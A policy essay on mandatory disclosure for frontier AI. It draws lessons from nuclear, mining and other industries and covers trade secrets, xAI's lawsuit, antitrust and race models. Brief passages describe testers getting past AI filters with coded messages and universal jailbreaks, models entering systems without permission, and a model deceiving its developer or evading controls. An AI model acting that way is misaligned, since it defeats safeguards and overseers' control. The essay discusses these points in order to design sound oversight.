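Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public sees neither the report nor the grade. But the industry's chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, and its mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant, may also read the reports.

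*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes a case in which criticism from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had little effect until the regulator acted. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. The institute's president then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and its two top executives soon left.

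Confidentiality helped because plant staff could admit mistakes to visiting engineers without the press reporting them. The visitors also understood what they saw, which few members of the public would have. And the companies had a strong reason to police each other, since another accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power altogether. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, but it is uncertain how much safer the institute made the plants. Every American operator belonged to it, which left no group for comparison, and the commission tightened its own rules in the same period.

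The fates of AI companies are also partly linked, because a catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring severe restrictions on all of them. But most American electricity companies in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so a plant in Pennsylvania lost nothing by showing a utility from Georgia how it trained its operators. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a visiting engineer from a competitor might leave with an algorithmic secret worth billions. An AI version of the institute would probably need inspectors who don't work for a rival, so it would lose some of the expertise and peer pressure that made the original effective.

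### Does frontier AI meet the same conditions?

Disclosure seems to change conduct when people can compare firms on the same measure and somebody other than the firm checks the figures. Someone who sees the figures, though not necessarily the public, must also be able to respond in a way that hurts the firm.

| Case | Comparable measure | Who could act | Cost to the firm | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
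| Restaurant grades | Score out of 100 | Diners | Lost customers | County inspectors |
| Mine safety records | Citations under federal rules | Investors | Lower share price | Federal inspectors |
| Fracking disclosures | Location, operator and chemicals of each well | Local press and campaigners | Protests and the threat of bans | Water tests that did not depend on operators |
| Heart surgery | Death rate, partly adjusted for illness | Patients and insurers | Lost reputation | State agencies, which could not see everything |
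| Toxics inventory | Weight of each chemical, often estimated | Investors and neighbours | Lower share price, bad press | Almost nobody at first |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | None that outsiders could use | The trade association | Very little | Nobody outside the company |
| Nuclear institute | Grade from 1 to 5 | Other operators, the insurer and the regulator | Higher premiums, embarrassment, closure | Visiting teams |
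| Frontier AI in 2026 | Few; companies choose many of their own tests | Business customers, investors and officials | Small fines, possible loss of trust | Mostly the company itself |

Frontier AI most lacks comparable measures. Los Angeles inspectors deducted the same points at every restaurant, five for food at the wrong temperature and three for cockroaches. There is no such list for a model that might help someone build a weapon, and Bommasani and colleagues note that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science. Regulators could require a common set of tests, but companies might respond as the heart surgeons did. A company graded on how often its model gives dangerous answers about biology could improve its grade by making the model refuse every difficult question, including those from doctors and vaccine researchers. To prevent this, the grade would also have to count wrongful refusals.

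Business customers can act on what they learn by buying elsewhere, and since November investors have been able to sell Anthropic's shares. The people most exposed to a catastrophe are harder to organise than the neighbours of a fracking well, because the risk from a frontier model is spread over everyone, while a well is in one place that a local newspaper can cover. National newspapers and campaign groups may be able to play the same role, but we can't tell from the fracking study, which found its effects by comparing one locality with another. Customers and investors also won't be able to tell from the states' anonymised summaries of AI incidents which company to avoid. The mine-safety rule did nearly the opposite, by attaching existing facts to the name of a company whose shares people could sell.

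Lawmakers could copy that rule fairly easily by requiring listed AI companies to report serious safety incidents in their SEC filings. If investors reacted as they did to the mines' danger notices, which were followed by a 0.41% fall, a company worth $1 trillion would lose about $4 billion in market value, or 4,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. But investors may react differently, because a danger notice can lead to fines or a closed mine, while an AI incident that harms strangers may cost the company little. Some might take a frightening test result as proof that a model is more capable than competing models. The rule would also not cover OpenAI until it sells shares to the public, just as the original did not cover mines whose owners did not report to the SEC.

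Of the conditions that help disclosure change conduct, governments can do the most about checking. U.S. federal inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. By contrast, most of what the public knows about frontier AI models comes from the companies that build them, and Illinois will not require outside audits until 2028. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that it also matters who pays the auditor.

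### Harms too rare to count

Even if frontier AI met all four conditions, it would differ from these industries in how often the relevant harms occur, which matters more. Restaurants, mines and wells cause harm often enough for customers and investors to see who is doing badly, and for researchers to see whether a rule has helped. The AI harms that worry lawmakers most may not happen at all until one kills many people.

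Even with hundreds of cases a year, it is hard to tell whether a disclosure law has reduced illness. Los Angeles had an average of 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s. A 20% fall would mean about 43 fewer, which would stand out if each case were independent, because chance alone would typically move the total by only about 15 a year. But food poisoning comes in outbreaks. In 2014 one outbreak, linked to a poultry company, put about 186 Californians in hospital, nearly a fifth of the state's usual yearly total for foodborne illness. One outbreak can therefore hide the whole effect of a law or create the appearance of one. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found that research designs strict enough to avoid false alarms could not detect even a large real effect.

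The effect of disclosure on catastrophes is much harder to measure because they are rare. Suppose AI would cause one disaster every ten years on average, and a disclosure law cut this to one every 20 years, which would be an enormous success. The chance of a decade without a disaster would be about 37% without the law and 61% with it, so a quiet decade would be weak evidence that the law had worked. It would take about 60 quiet years for the evidence to favour the law by 20 to 1. A reckless company could also go years without an accident and show customers the same clean record as a careful one.

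Because disasters are rare, regulators of other dangerous industries count smaller failures that might lead to one. The mine-safety rule mainly publicised citations, which are far more common than deaths, and the nuclear institute tracks events such as emergency shutdowns. AI companies could record how often testers get past a model's safeguards, how long repairs take, and how often a model enters a system it has no permission to use. These failures are already frequent enough to compare between companies, or soon will be.

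It is hard to know whether fewer small failures mean fewer catastrophes. At the mines, injuries fell along with citations, though experts had disputed whether obeying the rules made miners safer. Nuclear engineers can calculate roughly how much a failed pump adds to the chance of a meltdown, because they know how the plant works. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation for a model that deceives its developer. A company might reduce every failure on the list and still miss one that could cause a catastrophe.

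A public count of near misses could also penalize the companies that look hardest for them. Those companies might then look less, much as surgeons responded by avoiding the sickest patients. Partly for this reason, nuclear operators share reports of their mishaps with one another largely in private. Publishing a count is safer when the company does not control it, for instance when an outside tester tries the same attacks on every company's model and publishes how many succeeded.

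## What does disclosure do to competition?

A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from a public count of how often testers got past its safeguards. Other disclosures could save that rival months of work, so the competitive disadvantage of openness depends on what a company reveals. Disclosure can also change how fast the industry moves, because a company that learns how close its rivals are may hurry or slow down.

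### How publication ends a trade secret

US law protects trade secrets against theft and breach of confidence. An engineer who takes a company's secret training method to a competitor breaks the law, and so does the competitor if it knowingly uses the method. But the competitor may use the same method if its own researchers discover it or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully. A patent would generally stop the competitor from using the method for 20 years, but to get one the company would have to publish a description of the invention.

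Publication permanently ends trade secret protection. If a company describes an unpatented method in a model card, anyone may copy it. The company can keep the protection if it shows the method only to an auditor or regulator who has a duty to keep it confidential.

A government that publishes a company's trade secrets may have to compensate the company. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide safety data, the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking property without compensation. Monsanto could claim compensation for data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted knowing that officials might publish it.

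### What would a rival most like to know?

Nobody seems to have measured what each kind of AI secret is worth, so the ranking below is a judgement based on what a competitor could do with the information.

| Rank | Secret | What a rival could do with it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training methods | Train better models, or equal ones for less | Until the rival finds the method or a better one |
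| 2 | Data sources and how the company filters them | Buy or collect the same data and skip failed experiments | Often longer than a single model |
| 3 | Computing budgets | Estimate the size and date of the next model | Months |
| 4 | Release plans | Time its own launch or cut its prices | Until the launch |
| 5 | Safety results | Learn which safeguards work, or advertise its own better result | Varies, but usually of little commercial value |

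Methods matter most to competition because a company can reuse them in every later model. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company eight months ahead in its methods could spend $500 million on computing for a model that would cost its rival $1 billion. A rival also benefits from learning which methods failed, since it can avoid paying to repeat the failures.

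Computing budgets are less useful to competitors, because a company that learns how many chips a rival has still needs the money to buy its own. Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosing these budgets can still reveal an upcoming training run.

The state laws on frontier AI deal mainly with safety results and precautions, so complying with them should reveal fairly few of a company's secrets. Safety results mostly describe what a model does, not how the company made it, though an exception is a result that reveals a new ability, as Anthropic's tests of Mythos did. A law that makes companies describe their data is more commercially intrusive, and it is the one xAI has challenged in court.

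### How long does a lead last?

In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about four months. Its 2024 estimate was five to 22 months, depending on the test.

The four-month gap between closed and open models is a poor measure of the advantage that secrecy gives. Closed developers often have more chips, money and staff, and might stay ahead even if they published everything. Developers of open models can also train on closed models' answers, a technique called distillation, which shortens the gap without revealing the original method. And the estimate compares only models that people can test. Anthropic held Mythos back for months, so its lead inside the company may have been longer than the estimate showed.

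A product's release can show rivals that an approach works even when the developer withholds the method, as happened with OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 as a model that reasons at length before answering. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Just over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, and published R1's weights and a description of its training method. OpenAI's secrecy may still have delayed its rivals.

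Secrets have leaked fairly quickly in older industries too. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) surveyed 100 American firms and found that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. If AI methods leak at least as fast, a company would lose little by publishing a method after a year or two, though it could lose a great deal by publishing on the day of discovery.

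### Does compulsory disclosure discourage innovation?

*Mandated Financial Reporting and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) tested whether European companies innovated less when they had to publish their accounts. Accounts can show a competitor that a small firm has found a very profitable product, even though they contain no formulas or designs.

The researchers used two sources of variation in disclosure. The first was European rules that required fuller accounts from companies above certain sizes. Countries set the limits differently, so the same industry could have many reporting firms in one country and few in another. The second was a sharper change in Germany, where only about one in ten private limited companies had complied with their duty to publish accounts. From 2007 the authorities enforced the rule with fines of €2,500 to €25,000, and compliance rose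 above 90%.

In both settings, compulsory reporting discouraged innovation. Other firms learned from the published accounts, but not enough to make up for the loss. Innovation also became more concentrated in a few large firms. A small company with one good product has more to lose from publishing its accounts than a conglomerate whose totals hide the profits of each product.

The study supports exempting small firms from costly disclosure, as the state AI laws partly do. It is weaker evidence about safety reports, because a competitor can't infer from a description of a company's biosecurity tests which of the company's products makes the most money. The frontier developers are also much larger than most of the firms in the study.

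Other research suggests that publishing technical knowledge can help an industry. Since late 2000, the United States has published most patent applications 18 months after filing, instead of waiting until it grants the patent. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared American patents affected by the change with unaffected European patents on the same inventions. Later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner, and firms seemed to duplicate less of each other's research. Firms that were one standard deviation more exposed to the change increased their research spending by 4%.

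But a patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention even after it is published, while an AI company that publishes an unpatented method gets no such protection. These results support sharing knowledge when the law preserves some reward for the discoverer, but they do not show that forcing companies to give away their methods would have the same effect.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that transparency can also advance competition directly. For example, if customers can compare how well models protect their data, a small developer with a safer product has a better chance of winning business from a famous one. Customers don't need to know the training method to make that comparison.

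### xAI's case against California

California's AB 2013, which is separate from SB 53, makes developers of generative AI publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the summary must cover twelve topics, including where the datasets came from and whether they contain copyrighted material. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued the state on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect.

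xAI argues that its choice of data is a trade secret and that publishing it would destroy its value. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that the law covers models developed before the legislature passed it, whose makers had no warning that they would have to describe their data. This strengthens xAI's claim somewhat, because the promise of confidentiality mattered so much in Monsanto's case. A 2002 tobacco case also helps xAI. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made each cigarette brand's ingredients public, holding that the law took the manufacturers' trade secrets.

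The state's supporters say AB 2013 demands much less. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label and notes that it need not include source code or model weights. Rashkovich is a lawyer at a group that filed a brief against xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance must destroy valuable secrets. How much the public gains is still unclear, because a company can protect its secrets by being vague. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), an illustrator might learn which dataset a company used and when it collected the data, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

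On 4 March 2026 a federal district judge refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. The judge accepted that a dataset might be a trade secret, but found that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A company that says only that its data is valuable hasn't shown which part of it rivals don't already know. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a more specific claim could succeed.

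The free-speech claim could have wider consequences. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and xAI says the law compels it to speak and discriminates against its viewpoint. The result depends largely on how strictly the courts examine the law:

- xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which the state must have a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law;
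- the district judge applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial public interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law;
- California wants the courts to apply the more lenient test for requirements to state plain facts about a product.

California says buyers need accurate information to choose between products. xAI argued in the district court that consumers don't care about training data. It also claims the law is too vague to follow, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes xAI's free-speech claim as the greatest threat to other disclosure laws. If courts applied strict scrutiny to training data disclosure, companies could use the same argument against SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies firmer grounds to sue and delay new rules.

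xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. At a hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of its case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate, as Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

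The climate ruling may matter more for safety reports than for data summaries. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. A list of data sources resembles the emissions reports the court allowed. A company's assessment of whether its model could cause a catastrophe is more like a report on financial risk, because it requires prediction and judgement. California could therefore win the xAI case and still find parts of SB 53 harder to defend.

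### What may rivals tell each other?

US antitrust law also limits how companies share information. It forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and a private exchange of plans between rivals can be evidence of such an agreement.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* separates technical warnings from commercial plans. Companies can usually share attack patterns, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Discussions of model capabilities, release dates, spending on training or the pace of development are riskier, because companies can use them to compete less. For example, if OpenAI tells Google how an attacker got past its safeguards, Google can protect its own customers. But if they tell each other when they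 plan to launch their next models, each can take longer without worrying that the other will launch first.

Some AI companies now want to slow development for the sake of safety. Amodei called for this in a September essay and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver to start work. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The Justice Department's Stanley Woodward was more welcoming and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, though he too thought existing law left enough room for safety work.

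Paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. They object to the companies coordinating, not to each one slowing down on its own. They say the coordination happened largely on 12 September, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly agreed with an essay by Anthropic's Amodei (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that ruling is not a finding that any agreement existed.

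The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives agreed to do something, not merely that they expressed the same opinion in public. Yet the case shows that making a statement openly does not remove the legal risk. European law can cover more conduct, because officials there can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement, as Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes in discussing pricing software.

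The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). New guidelines could reassure companies about sharing warnings. They would not bind private plaintiffs, though courts might find them persuasive.

### When rivals know how close they are

Antitrust officials worry that companies will compete too little if they know their rivals' plans, but in a race to build a dangerous technology, that knowledge might make them compete too hard.

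In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of capability and then chooses its level of safety, a number from 0 to 1 that is the probability of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI.

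The choice also depends on enmity, the model's term for how much a firm minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe. Suppose two firms, A and B, mind this as much as a disaster. Capabilities run from 0 to 1, and both firms know that A has 0.7 and B has 0.6. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.2. B could then choose 0.39, score 0.21 and win. Each firm would keep reducing its safety in response to the other until B had no precautions left and scored 0.6. A could match that score with a safety level of 0.1 and would win, because the more capable firm wins ties in the model. The chance of disaster would then be 90%.

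If B's capability were only 0.1, B could score no more than 0.1 even without precautions, so A could choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win.

If neither firm knew its own capability or its rival's, each would choose a precaution level of 0.5. A firm that took more precautions would lose too often, and one that took fewer would run too much risk when it won.

| What the firms know | A's lead | Chance of avoiding disaster |
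|---|---|---|
| Neither firm's capability | Unknown | 50% |
| Both capabilities | 0.1 | 10% |
| Both capabilities | 0.6 | 60% |
| Both capabilities, averaged over all possible pairs | 0.33 on average | 33% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the average danger because large leads are uncommon. If every capability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the leader is ahead by more than 0.5 in only a quarter of cases. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that information about capabilities, including a team's information about its own, can increase the danger.

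But a real company knows roughly how good its own models are. If each firm in the example knew only its own capability, the average chance of avoiding disaster would be 33%, the same as if it knew both firms' capabilities. Revealing capabilities would then make close races more dangerous and unequal ones safer, without changing the average. If the firms were less hostile and minded a rival's safe success only half as much as a disaster, revealing both capabilities would raise the average from 44% to 58%. Revealing them can instead lower the average when differences in skill matter more than differences in precautions.

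Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2023) study similar races between states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They too find that the effect of revealing capabilities depends on the race. Disclosure can reduce risk when it shows that rivals are far apart, but is dangerous when it shows they are nearly level.

In these models, the race has a single finish line, whereas AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another and kept selling products. Companies can also test each other's released AI models, so publishing another capability score adds little to what rivals know. Rivals know much less about models used internally. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff using Mythos Preview. A rival that believed the figure might conclude that it had to automate its own research quickly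 or fall behind permanently.

### Exaggerated fears

Secrecy can speed up a race too, because people who can't see a rival's progress may imagine the worst. In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence had used satellite photographs to help cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. President Kennedy had already sped up the American missile programme by then, and better information earlier might have weakened the case for doing so.

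However, a leader that learns it is far ahead does not always slow down. In late 1944, Allied investigators found evidence that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb had helped start the Manhattan Project, but by then the people running the project had other uses for the bomb in mind, and the work continued. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. An AI company would also have reasons to keep going, including revenue and the payments it owes for computing.

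Companies may be able to avoid some of these problems by publishing their precautions and reporting their progress privately. If a company says that it tests every new model for three months before release, its rivals learn that they don't need to skip their own tests to keep up, but not how good its next model is. But if it publishes the share of its research that models now do, rivals can estimate how fast they would have to move.

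The two kinds of information are not always separable. A company that announces stronger protection for a new model also hints that the model is dangerous enough to need it. When Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run, competitors learned that they had at least six weeks to catch up. But Anthropic also offered to slow down further if others verifiably did the same, and that offer could not work if every company hid its precautions.

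Reporting progress only to a regulator would keep rivals from reacting to every advance, but would not by itself calm exaggerated fears. A regulator with figures from every company could correct a false rumour that one of them was about to automate all its research, without publishing anyone's numbers. This would work only if the companies believed the regulator. If the rumour were true, the regulator would have to stay silent or choose its words carefully.

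## Which facts are too dangerous to publish?

Some of the facts that rivals might misuse could also help a thief, a hostile government or someone trying to build a weapon, or help an AI model evade its developer's controls. Companies sometimes treat these dangers as a reason to keep a whole subject secret, when a delay or a less detailed account would be enough.

A fact becomes safer to publish after a delay if someone fixes the problem in the meantime or the fact goes out of date. Publishing a summary instead is safer if the details are the dangerous part.

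| Information | Who could misuse it | Does waiting help? | Does a summary help? | What the public loses if it stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone with the chips to run them | Yes, once equally capable models are free to download | No; a description can't replace the weights | Independent study of how the model works inside |
| Algorithmic secrets | Rivals and secret government projects | Partly, as others discover the same methods | Partly; it still shows that an improvement is possible | Evidence on how fast AI is improving and whether new methods are riskier |
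| Unrepaired weaknesses | Hackers and people trying to get past safeguards | Yes, if someone can repair them | Yes, for a short time | A warning to take precautions |
| Details of safeguards | Attackers and misbehaving models | Only once the company has replaced them | Yes | The means to judge whether they work |
| Hazardous test results | People seeking weapons | Often for software, rarely for biology | Usually | The evidence behind a company's safety claims |
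| Governance and process | Almost nobody | No need | No need | The means to hold anyone responsible |

The case for secrecy is clearest for model weights. A thief who has them can remove the model's safeguards and run it without supervision, and the company can't get the copy back. But Bommasani and colleagues note that several kinds of safety research need the close inspection that open weights allow, so even here secrecy does some harm.

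Training methods are less dangerous in most hands. A criminal gang lacks the chips to do much with one, but a government with a secret AI project could use it to get more from the chips it has. A company can report its progress without describing its methods, for example by saying that it now needs half as much computing power for the same result. The public would still not know whether the new method had made the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

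Test results vary more in how dangerous they are to publish. A company might find that its model can guide a beginner through seven of the ten steps needed to make a pathogen. Officials could see from that figure that the danger is serious. But an attacker could learn from a list of the three failed steps where he needs other help, and the list would be just as useful a year later, because nobody can patch human biology the way they patch software. Without the list, though, outside scientists can't judge whether the company chose the right ten steps.

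In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. AI safeguards do not yet meet that standard. An attacker with an exact copy of the filter that blocks dangerous questions could privately try millions of phrasings until one got through.

But hiding a filter doesn't make it strong. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers unreleased versions of their filters. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found several ways past them, including coded messages and "universal jailbreaks", which work across many kinds of question. The companies used these findings to strengthen the filters.

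Facts about governance are rarely dangerous to publish. An attacker gains nothing from knowing who can halt a release or how often the board discusses safety. There are small exceptions, such as the names of employees with access to model weights, because a spy might bribe or threaten them. The number of such employees would be safe to publish.

### How software makers handle dangerous facts

People who find flaws in software have long had to decide when to publish them. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets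 only seven days.

The extra month can make a large difference. If 1,000 hospitals use a program and 900 install the repair within 30 days, publishing the details on the day of the repair would help attackers enter all 1,000, while publishing 30 days later would help them enter only the 100 that hadn't installed it. The deadline matters too, because without one the maker could put off the repair for years while someone else found the same flaw.

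Bommasani and colleagues want similar practices for AI, but these are harder to apply to flaws in AI models because a trick that defeats one language model's safeguards often works on others. Whoever finds one may need to warn a dozen companies at once. Bommasani and colleagues therefore call for a system to pass each warning to everyone who needs to act, including suppliers of training data and businesses that build on the models.

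A flaw may also have no complete fix. A programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code, but an AI developer may only be able to make an attack succeed less often. Nobody can repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Publishing such a flaw after 90 days would help attackers without protecting those copies, though it would warn businesses not to rely on the model.

People who find flaws also need protection. Developers' terms of service often forbid the testing that reveals flaws, so a researcher who reports one may lose her account or face a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for this work.

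Lawmakers could still borrow the idea of a deadline by letting the states' public-records exemption for incident reports lapse after a fixed period unless the company showed that the weakness was still dangerous. This would work for a flaw in a company's servers but not for a recipe for a pathogen.

### Is security a pretext?

A company that wants to hide a fact from its rivals has a reason to call it dangerous, since the public is more likely to accept secrecy for the sake of security than for commercial advantage. Outsiders can't be sure of a company's motives, but they have grounds to doubt a security reason if other companies publish the same fact without harm, if the company won't show it even to a regulator who can keep it secret, or if the secrecy outlasts the danger.

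The best evidence that the danger is exaggerated is that most companies in the 2025 Transparency Index described how they protect their weights, according to Wan and colleagues with little or no loss of security. That seems right, since a thief learns almost nothing from reading that two employees must approve every copy of the weights. The employees' names or a list of servers awaiting repair would be much more useful to him, but nobody is asking companies to publish those.

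Google worries that naming its data sources would help someone plant harmful material in them. This concern is harder to judge, because such attacks are real. But Bommasani and colleagues list the same danger as a reason for openness, presumably because outsiders can check a source only if they know the company uses it. An attacker can already guess that a language model was trained on the largest public websites. The danger might justify hiding a small, obscure source, but it is a weak reason to hide a deal with a large publisher.

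When a company cites safety as a reason to keep an algorithm secret, it is almost impossible to tell whether the concern is real or a pretext. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it left the training method out of its GPT-4 report. Both reasons may have been sincere, because a method that would help a rival would also help a hostile government. Some companies, such as Anthropic in the Transparency Index, openly give commercial reasons instead.

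Outsiders can miss a danger even when a company redacts in good faith. An evaluator at METR describes the problem in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, after working on a report about the risk of losing control of AI at four companies. METR could only ask the companies questions that were obviously connected to that risk. It could ask whether any model reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four said no, but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of their training, which might have revealed a problem nobody had thought of. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the staff whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

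The companies could also redact what they had shared, so for months only a small group at METR could discuss it. When more people joined the discussion, they raised many new considerations. This drawback of secrecy is easy to overlook because neither the company nor the evaluator can predict which facts an outsider would find alarming.

### Openness now and openness later

Bostrom asked in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* whether the world would be better off if AI developers were more open. He wrote it eight years before he proposed open global investment, when the leading companies still published much of their research. His answer depends on what a company reveals and on how close the world is to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

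| Openness about | In the near term | As superintelligence approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Science and code | Good: useful tools spread at little cost | Probably harmful: the race becomes closer |
| Safety methods | Good | Good, if it reveals little else |
| Capabilities | Good: people can prepare | Mixed: governments have more warning, but companies may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Good: it builds trust | Good: rivals have less reason to fear losing |

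Bostrom's main worry about publishing science and code is that it takes away the leading developer's chance to pause. When everyone has the same methods, leads shrink. If a new system needs six months of work on its controls, a developer with a one-year lead can do the work and still be ahead. A developer with a one-month lead could do it only by letting a competitor overtake it, perhaps a less careful one. A small lead would also make it harder for the developer to accept a safety measure that slowed its system.

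But outsiders can help make AI safe, and Bostrom suggests that they may help more with safety than with performance. A company soon finds out if its model can't write working code, but it may not find out that the model is unsafe until something goes wrong, so it can more easily deceive itself about safety. Outsiders don't share its hopes for the product and may see the danger sooner.

He is less sure about openness on capabilities. If a company reveals what its best model can do, a government can see when to step in or even take over the company. Whether that is good depends on the government and on who would control the AI otherwise. Openness about goals is easier to support, because companies that expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it.

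Whether faster progress is good also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's people die each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today might welcome openness because it could bring the benefits of advanced AI sooner. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would care much more about avoiding a catastrophe.

Bostrom considers a compromise in which a developer publishes freely at first and stops when the technology becomes dangerous. But he notes that if the developer can stop whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits later. OpenAI's retreat from its founding promise to encourage publication supports his point, whatever the company's reasons were.

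His argument assumes that a developer can pause only if it is far enough ahead. An enforceable agreement to slow down would give every developer time for safety work and make it less dangerous to publish methods.

### Total research transparency

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes an agreement of this kind. In its scenario, the United States and China regulate AI together and delay superintelligence until 2040. The project, a research group that earlier published the scenario *AI 2027*, calls its proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

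The difference matters because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, America makes only good choices in the scenario. Rodriguez and Cox report that the project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, thinks that even then there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

The two governments would need to see enough of each other's research to know that neither was cheating. The project compares four ways to do this, with guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak under the first three.

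| Regime | What outsiders would see | What would stay closed | Guess at the share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all methods, code and experiments, almost at once | Weights, some training data and a few other details | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, possibly with redactions | The rest of the research, except what researchers remember when they leave | 47% |
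| Algorithmic security | The finished models, through ordinary use | All the research; researchers and auditors stay on site and send nothing out | 14% |
| Shutdown | Checks that nobody is doing large-scale AI research | Nothing new to hide | No new methods to leak |

The percentages are very rough guesses, and the project says its members are not security experts. The percentages also don't reflect how quickly the methods would leak, though a secret project would gain far more from a method that leaked after a week than from one that leaked after three years. The first figure is below 100% because some progress comes from better training data, much of which would stay closed even under total transparency.

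The project's preferred policy is total research transparency. Companies would still own their data centres, but they would do all their advanced research in centres that both governments monitored. Separate centres would run approved models for customers. Nobody, including the company's own staff, could look directly at the weights. Almost everything else, including code and the reasoning that models write out as they work, would be open to anyone who asked. The public could also buy computing time in the research centres and run their own experiments on a half-trained model.

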